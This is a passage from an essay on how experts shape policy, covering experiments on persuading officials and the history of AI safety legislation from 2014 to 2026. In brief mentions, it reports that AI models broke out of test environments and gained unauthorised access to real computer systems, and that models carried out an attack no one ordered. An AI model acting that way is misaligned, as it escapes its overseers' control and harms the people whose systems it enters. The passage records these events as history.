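| Statistically significant benefit / positive but not significant | 30% / 25% |

Only the first difference, between existing and new messages, is large enough to rule out chance with any confidence. A department that already sent a letter could just change the wording, but a new letter needed someone to keep sending it after the outside team left, and usually nobody did. Cities abandoned two new messages that had improved results by more than 20 percentage points. Researchers and practitioners predicted that existing messages would have an advantage of only 11 points, a fifth of the real gap.

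DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. They found the same gap when they compared trials within a single city, and when they looked at online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. But they could not randomly assign which cities had an existing letter, so the departments that had one may have differed in other ways. When asked what would help, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

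They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message. If this holds more generally, a prepared proposal has a better chance when it amends something an office already does. Similarly, NASA started quickly because it took over working laboratories. An expert community in a new field has fewer routines to build on, and may have to persuade leaders to create an office before anyone can carry out its proposal.

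### From a briefing to a vote

Mayors and city departments could act alone, but a legislator has to win over colleagues. The political scientist Adam Zelizer studied this by working as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a southern American state. He explains in the podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022) that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. He briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills, with a page of research on each bill and a short discussion. It took about 20 briefings to gain one extra cosponsor, a legislator who publicly backs a bill.

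Zelizer repeated the experiment a year later to see whether the information spread. Legislators in this state shared offices, and the effect on a briefed legislator's office-mate was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator. A study that measures only the briefed legislators will therefore miss some of the persuasion. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, found that the briefings persuaded only legislators who were already inclined to support a bill.

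One of the bills would have helped students training as military officers, who were losing part of a state scholarship because their extra classes counted toward its limit. The bill was hard to object to, but it failed because it might have cost around $500,000 and the state had no money to spare. Zelizer estimated how far support spread, but he warns against applying the estimate to contested subjects, which legislators already know more about. None of these experiments shows that expert information can get a contested law passed.

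### Briefings on AI risk without a comparison group

No randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested ways of persuading legislators about the risks of AI. The closest evidence comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI and briefs British parliamentarians one at a time. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had by May 2026 signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, about 48.5% signed. A year earlier, *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* had put the success rate at one in three.

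These are high rates for a small team that relied mostly on cold emails, but they do not show how much the briefings achieved. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the email. AI was also in the news more each year, so some politicians would have signed anyway, and later signers could see that colleagues had signed safely. Lgonza belongs to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

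ControlAI could have learned much more with little extra effort by inviting a random half of its contact list first and the rest the following year. The difference in signatures between the two halves would then have measured the effect of an invitation. Even a clear difference would have shown only that invitations lead officials to sign a public statement, which is easier than voting for a bill against their party's wishes.

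### Trust, appointments and opposition

The elite-persuasion account is about relationships that last for years, but the longest treatment in these experiments was a meeting of under an hour. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. A first briefing might have most of the effect, in which case years of further contact would add little. Or officials might follow advice that requires a sacrifice only when it comes from someone they have learned to trust. Vivalt, Coville and Kc offer some evidence that trust matters in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*. They asked officials to choose between imaginary education programmes, and found that a local expert's recommendation was worth as much to them as 5 extra percentage points of school enrolment. However, the choices had no real consequences for the officials, and the sample was small, with 156 people at five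 workshops according to the World Bank.

Experts can also gain influence through appointments, as the arms controllers did under Kennedy, but researchers cannot assign cabinet posts at random. As a partial substitute, the political scientist Christian Fong studied members of the US Congress who joined a committee in the middle of a session, often because someone had died or resigned. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so there was little disagreement left to remove. Fong's result suggests that a post gives a person's views more weight with people who already trust them, though the seats were not assigned at random, since party leaders chose who got them.

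Nobody in these experiments was paid to argue the other side, but in a real dispute opponents brief the same officials, often with more staff. Lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters over about the same period as ControlAI's campaign, and about one with ControlAI, which was mainly approaching backbenchers. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* combined a survey of 129 American state legislators with case studies of state AI bills. Support for regulating AI had at first crossed party lines, but there was less room for bipartisan support once lobbying became coordinated. An experiment that ends before lobbying begins will probably overstate the effect of information on officials.

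Rare decisions are even harder to study. Reagan decided only once whether to accept a 50% cut in CFCs, and an average result across 1,818 mayors is a poor guide to what influenced him.

### A better test

State legislatures would suit a more demanding experiment, because there are thousands of legislators and many have little expert help. Researchers could give one group of offices regular contact with an adviser for three years. A second group would get a finished bill that fitted existing state law, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. Every year, they would ask legislators privately about their beliefs. They would also record what legislators said at hearings, which bills they sponsored, how they voted, and what opposing lobbyists did.

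A shock during those three years would reach all four groups at once. The crisis-and-proposal account predicts that the offices with a finished bill would then make more progress than the others. The elite-persuasion account predicts that the offices with an adviser would already have begun to act.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10% of legislators would normally sponsor a measure of this kind, and an adviser raised that to 15%. Researchers would need about 1,400 legislators for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect an equally large gain from combining an adviser with a bill, beyond their separate effects, they would need about 5,500, three-quarters of all state legislators in the country. Because legislators influence their colleagues, researchers might have to assign whole offices or committees to a group, which would require even more legislators.

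A cheaper experiment could use fellowships that place scientists in legislators' offices. When two equally suitable offices want the same fellow, the organisers could toss a coin to decide which one gets the fellow, then follow both offices for several years.

Some decisions are too rare to study with randomised experiments, but researchers could at least survey senior officials every year, before anyone knows whether a crisis is coming. Historians would then depend less on lucky finds like the minutes of Eisenhower's March 1957 meeting.

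## AI safety's influence on policy from 2014 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people who feared that advanced AI could cause severe harm had been trying to persuade scientists and officials for at least eight years. Since then, governments have held summits, founded testing institutes and passed laws, and in 2026 the American government forced a company to withdraw its most advanced models. Process tracing is harder here than in the older cases because most of the internal minutes and memoranda are still closed, but drafts, dates and public statements can show where many of the measures came from.

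### Eight years of persuasion before ChatGPT

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than themselves. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico to discuss the problem, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Attendees at a second meeting, at Asilomar in California in 2017, agreed on 23 principles for AI development. Research groups developed at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley and inside OpenAI and DeepMind, so the community had members in the companies it hoped to influence.

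The AI safety community had little effect on governments at first. A White House report of October 2016 discussed superintelligence and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. Five years later, the British government wrote in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk from "non-aligned" general AI seriously. This statement came 14 months before ChatGPT's release and is the sort of early shift that the elite-persuasion account predicts. But it was only one sentence in a long document, and no legislation accompanied it.

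In Washington, some experts moved into government. Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for much of the research on AI safety. By the end of 2021, Matheny and two colleagues, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, were working in Joe Biden's White House. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a subject CSET had studied in detail. No focusing event came before the restrictions, but the experts had a receptive audience because officials in both parties already wanted to slow China's military progress.

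### What 63 federal documents mentioned

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff examined how the American government thought about AI before ChatGPT. He analysed about 2,300 pages in 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that federal officials had listed as key to AI policy. He counted 274 references to events that might have drawn attention to AI, and nearly 96% were to economic, technical or geopolitical developments. Only ten documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, although the press had by then covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars.

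Schiff defined a focusing event more loosely than Birkland did, so a strict count would be even lower. He also grouped experts' warnings with economic and technical events, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how much attention the warnings received. He examined the warnings separately and found that the widely reported ones from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were "hardly present".

Yet 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation. This resembles the slow spread of ideas that Weiss called enlightenment. Officials had picked up a vocabulary of trust, fairness and safety without tying it to particular events, and often without proposing anything specific. Schiff did all the coding himself and read mainly executive-branch documents, so he may have missed incidents that influenced Congress.

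### Whether ChatGPT was a focusing event

ChatGPT meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its release was sudden, and officials could try it on the same day as everyone else. But it had harmed nobody, it threatened no particular region or group, and attention to it grew over months.

ChatGPT was alarming mainly because of what experts said about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists also had to explain why the ozone hole mattered, but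 they had measured a loss of ozone, while ChatGPT's critics were extrapolating from a product that most people enjoyed.

So ChatGPT opened a policy window without being a focusing event in the strict sense. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how far the window opened: OpenAI itself called for licences for powerful models, the European Union hurried to change its AI Act, and governments met for a safety summit. Why they chose these measures still has to be explained.

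### Where the measures of 2023 came from

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among many other provisions, it required companies to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The nearest sources for these requirements date from July 2023. That month seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposed registration and reporting requirements for the most capable models. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, which Matheny had left the White House to run, had played a key role in drafting the order.

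Biden's 2023 executive order on AI looks more like the Sputnik education bill than the Chernobyl treaties. Officials had no finished text when ChatGPT appeared, but specialists who already knew each other, some of them in government, could write one within a year. Because Biden relied on executive power, his successor could cancel the order just as easily, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

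In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI safety summit. It was held at Bletchley Park that November, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute the same week. Jess Whittlestone, a British policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed in a 2021 paper that governments build the capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. The institutes do much of what they described, though officials may not have worked from the paper. Sunak chose an outsider, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to lead the British effort. Hogarth had published an essay in April 2023 warning of a race to "God-like AI", and two months later he was running the government taskforce that became the British institute.

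The best evidence of preparation comes from Europe. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and others argued that this left a gap. National governments began adding provisions on general-purpose systems in November 2021 and adopted a joint position containing such rules on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, far too late to have shaped the text.

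The final law went further by putting extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Negotiators did not agree on these rules until December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace them with self-regulation. ChatGPT's release therefore probably explains why the rules became so much stricter, though it cannot explain why Europe decided to cover general-purpose AI.

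### A window too small for its ambitions

By late 2024, some people in AI policy thought the advocates had overreached. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the political opportunity that opened in 2022 had been too small for the policies they pursued. A Californian safety bill had failed, Biden's executive order was in danger, and the European law had used up much goodwill. Only Britain, under a new government, seemed to be keeping its commitments.

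Leicht, who worked at an AI policy think tank, gave two main reasons. The advocates wanted rules for dangers that did not yet exist, so the burdens would come immediately and the benefits only later. They also had to describe those dangers vividly. Some officials came to believe that AI would soon help terrorists make pathogens, and when early tests found only limited risk, the advocates lost credibility. The campaigns also created an organised opposition that would mobilise faster next time.

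He thought the safety institutes were the period's best result, because they built expertise and hardly anyone had opposed their creation. This part of his argument has held up. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported, but did not close it. Meanwhile, political interest in AI safety kept falling. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* notes that the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in early 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety.

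Leicht doubted that two years of advocacy had made strong safety laws by 2028 much more likely. This can't be tested, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the advocacy. He also said that his argument depended on dangers growing fairly smoothly, with smaller harms coming first as warnings. If the first serious accident were a catastrophe, pushing early would have been right.

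### Laws from California and New York

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, after publishing an outline the previous September. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and Encode, a youth group concerned with AI. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. The bill passed both houses, but many technology companies, investors and academics fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

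Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that the state make companies disclose more about their safety practices. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Large developers must now publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

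The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the move from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The content of the new laws can also be traced to the companies' own safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a plan for matching safety measures to a model's abilities, which drew on the ideas of an evaluation group now called METR. Other developers wrote similar plans, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish theirs. California turned the leading companies' existing promise into a legal duty, much as governments turned voluntary guidelines into treaties after Chernobyl.

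No disaster prompted either law. Both passed while the federal government was hostile to AI regulation and some senators were trying to stop states from regulating AI, which is hard to reconcile with the view that experts need a crisis to gain influence. On the elite-persuasion account, an organised community should win measures slowly and in parts under these conditions, and it did, though it had to settle for much less than SB 1047.

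### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate afterwards, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national-security risks.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way, since the order invoked no statute allowing it.

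Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable, its public version. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on use by foreigners, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for permission to release it widely. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing. The administration finished the details of its "voluntary framework" in August but kept them secret. In October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

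Mythos is a better candidate for a focusing event than ChatGPT. The announcement was sudden and pointed to a specific future harm, and an order followed within eight weeks. However, Anthropic knew about the model long before officials did and controlled the timing of the announcement. Nobody has produced an earlier draft of the order. Its provision for access before release resembles the agreements that the American safety institute made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and officials may have built on them. They could equally have arrived at the idea independently, because anyone worried about a dangerous release will want to see the model first.

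### A resignation that 100 million people saw

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. People in AI debates call such an event a warning shot, meaning one that falls short of catastrophe but makes a larger danger credible. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

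In the second week of September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention, which grew when the heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's warning with similar earlier ones, often from better-known people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him, and within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

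The message had barely changed, so a change in the audience is the more likely explanation. Lichtenberg points to opposition to building data centres, which became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby. People who were already angry with AI companies were ready to believe the worst of them. He also raises the possibility that posts like this sometimes spread through luck and imitation, in which case the size of the audience is no evidence of whether the claim is true. Neither explanation gives much weight to the summer's escapes, which had given people a concrete reason to take Coxon seriously. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* covered Coxon and the escapes together.

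Letters written at the time help to separate these causes. That week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to their leaders asking for a vote on an AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a passage in which they based their case on "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into websites. A coalition of campaign groups cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers in its own letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). Coxon seems to have drawn attention to evidence that already existed.

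### The bills that were waiting

Several proposals existed before Coxon resigned. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill to set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026 and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. No more than two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce another bill the following week.

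With the June draft, a company's voluntary policy of 2023 reached a federal bill by way of two state laws. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that the draft's transparency rules resemble those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same basic terms, including "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", with a few changes. For instance, the state laws count a catastrophe only if the deaths or damage come from a single incident, and the federal draft dropped that condition. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also incorporated an older bipartisan bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis.

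The idea of independent verifiers is even older. In 2019 Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business. Fathom, a non-profit, later promoted a similar scheme. Its head, Andrew Freedman, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". This is about as close as American AI policy comes to Kingdon's description of solutions that exist before the problems they are attached to, although Freedman's endorsement does not prove that Fathom supplied the act's text.

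Congress did not act quickly, even though draft legislation was ready and the public was alarmed. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The speaker, Mike Johnson, planned no action before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In Kingdon's model, a president and a speaker who oppose action can keep a policy window closed, whatever is happening in the problem and policy streams.

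The proposals grew stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan leads it, and Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined.
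- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others on their own initiative. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of this would start only after 18 months.

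The limit on the growth of capabilities resembles a request in the July letter from AI company employees, who had asked for ways to pace development, but no published document connects the two. The change on state laws is easier to explain, because the main objection to the June draft had been that it would override them. Bullock thought that draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws.

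### Drafts, carriers and results

The table lists the traced measures. "No evidence found" means that no public document or account identifies a source, though officials may have had one. The event named for each measure came before it but may not have caused it.

| Measure | Triggering event | Earlier draft or source | Carrier | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | ChatGPT and the warnings of spring 2023 | Company promises and *Frontier AI Regulation*, both July 2023 | White House staff, with help from RAND | Revoked January 2025 |
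| Bletchley summit and safety institutes, November 2023 | The same | Possibly the 2021 proposal by Whittlestone and Clark | Sunak and Hogarth in Britain; the Biden White House | Institutes survive under new names; summits turned to other subjects |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | None for the first version; ChatGPT for the stricter one | Governments' drafts from November 2021 | National governments and members of the European Parliament; the Future of Life Institute lobbied | Law since August 2024 |
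| California's SB 1047 | No single event | Wiener's outline of September 2023 | Wiener and safety groups | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | No single event | SB 1047, company safety plans and the 2025 expert report | Wiener | Signed September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No single event | SB 1047, then SB 53 | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, state legislators | Signed December 2025 |
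| US executive order, June 2026 | Mythos | No evidence found | White House officials; no evidence found of individual authors | In force, with details secret |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Public release of Fable | No evidence found | Commerce Department | Models back on 1 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Mythos and the summer escapes | Great American AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE | Obernolte and Trahan, then Trahan | Not passed |
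| MONITOR Act | The escapes and Coxon's resignation | No evidence found | Adam Schiff | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | The same | Possibly the employees' letter of July 2026 | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft |

The European rules, the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which all went through a legislature, have the clearest earlier drafts. The executive actions came faster, and their origins are the most obscure. This difference may reflect the available records more than the amount of preparation, since legislatures publish their drafts and the White House does not. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the quickest responses to a shock, which matter most to the crisis-and-proposal account.

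### Industry interest and national security

Some critics attribute much of this history to AI companies rather than independent experts. Leicht recalls that opponents called safety rules regulatory capture, meaning that the rules served the companies they were supposed to control, because the leading developers' own plans already asked for extensive testing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a similar charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and win rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

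The charge fits some of the evidence. SB 53 requires little of the leading companies that they had not already promised, and Anthropic endorsed it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. He noted that Anthropic had long justified building advanced AI partly on the grounds that doing so would give it influence in Washington. If he has read the draft correctly, placing safety-minded people in a leading company helped produce a weaker bill than outsiders wanted.

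Industry interest explains less about why the subject came up. Many warnings came before the companies had products to protect, and some people gave up money to make them. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon gave up his stake in Anthropic to leave. Companies also fought SB 1047, the bill that safety groups most wanted. As with DuPont and CFCs, commercial interest seems to have determined which rules were easy to adopt more than whether officials worried about the problem.

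National security is a stronger rival explanation for the events of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the June order in a series on AI and cybersecurity and explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. Defence officials would have worried about a model that breaks into computer systems even if nobody had written about superintelligence. Trump's words support this reading. In September he dismissed the risk of an AI takeover, which AI safety researchers consider the most serious danger, although three months earlier his administration had blocked a model over security fears similar to those raised by an ordinary weapon.

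Conner also raises the possibility that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and had tried to label it a supply-chain risk. But he accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. The request to OpenAI two weeks later also suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole reason, unless officials made that request in order to appear even-handed.

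AI safety researchers may still have influenced the response less directly. They had argued since before ChatGPT that governments should test advanced models themselves, and when security officials became alarmed in 2026, the United States already had an institute for that purpose. The White House went further in the autumn. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Wiener had included this requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

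## Crisis exercises and the dispute over preparing for an AI crisis

Some researchers think governments should prepare for the next alarm about AI by drafting treaties, laws and emergency procedures now. Others in AI policy think any plan that depends on a crisis is a gamble, and some find such plans distasteful.

### Treaties to keep in a drawer

Chatham House, a British policy institute, published the fullest case for preparing in March 2026. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) start from the view that binding international rules on the most advanced AI are nearly impossible at present. The United States does not want to constrain its companies, China will not let outsiders inspect its models, and smaller countries want investment and access. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only when doing nothing becomes too damaging,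 for instance after an AI failure freezes the financial system.

Their main proposal is an "off-the-shelf" treaty, which governments would draft in advance and leave dormant until they wanted it. They would first settle its scope, main duties and technical language, and put off the hardest arguments about enforcement and cost. The treaty would be divided into modules, so that governments could use different parts for a banking crisis and for an AI-designed pathogen.

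Governments would also agree on "red lines", the kinds or levels of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would start a fixed procedure, such as reporting the threat to other countries. AI safety institutes, which mostly do research and give advice, would get money and a formal role in responding to a crisis. Each government would decide beforehand which conditions give it emergency powers over AI companies, with courts and legislatures as a check.

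Wilkinson and colleagues' best example of a draft prepared in advance is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led text was ready years before governments agreed to it. The case shows that an existing draft can save time, but no disaster preceded the agreement. Diplomats worked through countries' positions in informal talks, so the case fits the elite-persuasion account at least as well.

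The paper's three main cases did involve a crisis. In one, the 2008 financial crisis, banks failed in all the major economies at once. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this response to shared harm, a well-understood cause, existing institutions and a few officials with the authority to act quickly. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

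In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computer files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the British response, and the government then centralised its handling of such attacks. Little changed internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

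COVID-19 is their example of failure. It killed more than 7 million people by official counts but produced few lasting international arrangements. They blame disputes over its origin, distrust of experts and a weak World Health Organization.

COVID-19 is a difficult example for anyone who recommends preparing. Binding International Health Regulations had been in force since 2007, and many governments had pandemic plans. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both later had high death tolls. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that preparation only improves the odds, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best".

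### Who wrote the drafts that crises made into law

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how AI advocates could influence governments in a crisis, makes the stronger claim that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people determine almost all the content of crisis legislation. It gives three American examples.

| Law | Shock | Time from shock to signature | Earlier material | Who produced it |
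|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 45 days | Surveillance powers that the Justice Department had already sought | Officials |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 18 days | A Treasury contingency plan from April 2008 | Officials |
| Cyber incident reporting law, 2022 | SolarWinds hack, made public in December 2020 | 15 months | A commission's report of March 2020 | Legislators, officials and outside experts |

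The essay seems to merge two documents when it describes a three-page bank rescue proposal that the Treasury drafted months before the crisis. The three-page document was the draft bill the Treasury sent to Congress in September 2008, days after Lehman collapsed. The earlier plan, from April, was a longer memorandum by two Treasury officials about buying mortgage assets from banks. That work sped up the law Congress passed, which was much longer than the draft bill and built around the same idea. But within two weeks the Treasury had decided to spend much of the money on shares in the banks, which the memorandum had listed as an alternative.

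The Patriot Act fits the claim better. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers, and Congress refused some of them. Congress accepted similar requests within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001.

The cyber law is harder to attribute to one shock, because a ransomware attack closed a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, between the SolarWinds hack and the law. According to the essay, the government also carried out roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations over five years, which suggests steady work by people who already agreed with them.

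*The Pre-Positioning Problem* acknowledges that all three laws came from relationships inside government. They are therefore weak evidence that an outside group can write a bill that Congress will adopt in an emergency. The cyber commission came closest, because outside experts sat on it beside members of Congress, but Congress had created it and chosen its subject.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) calls on Congress to set up a similar body for AI, citing the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September. Reform can be slow when a commission starts only after a crisis. The 11 September commission reported in July 2004, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that December, more than three years after the attacks. Baird therefore wants some measures at once, including independent reviewers inside AI companies,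 while a commission works on the rest.

### Senior officials rehearse a crisis

Crisis exercises can show whether officials would know what to do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, one each for Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks.

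In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded. Ministers could pressure the developer, but this would mean admitting a failure and acting against a national champion. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download and run it, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

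The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, when they could have been responding. They concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They also wanted a survey of which national systems were most exposed, and their own means of testing AI models, because they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. International negotiations were too slow to help, so they asked for arrangements that countries could activate quickly. They thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad public warnings.

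These requests closely match Chatham House's recommendations but do not independently confirm them. The scenario left the officials with no reliable way to test the model, so they asked for one. An institute that tests models had also helped develop the exercise. At most 60 people took part, and there was no comparison group.

A simulation is good at finding gaps. If nobody in the room knows who can order a company to withdraw a model, people outside it probably don't know either. It is much worse at predicting decisions, because the players won't lose an election over their choices and no company is threatening to move its investment elsewhere. A simulation may also change what its players believe, which would make it a form of persuasion.

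RAND published its findings on 1 July. Three weeks later, a real incident reversed two features of the scenario. AI models carried out an attack that no criminal had ordered, and the victim used an open-weight model to defend itself.

### One hack and many remedies

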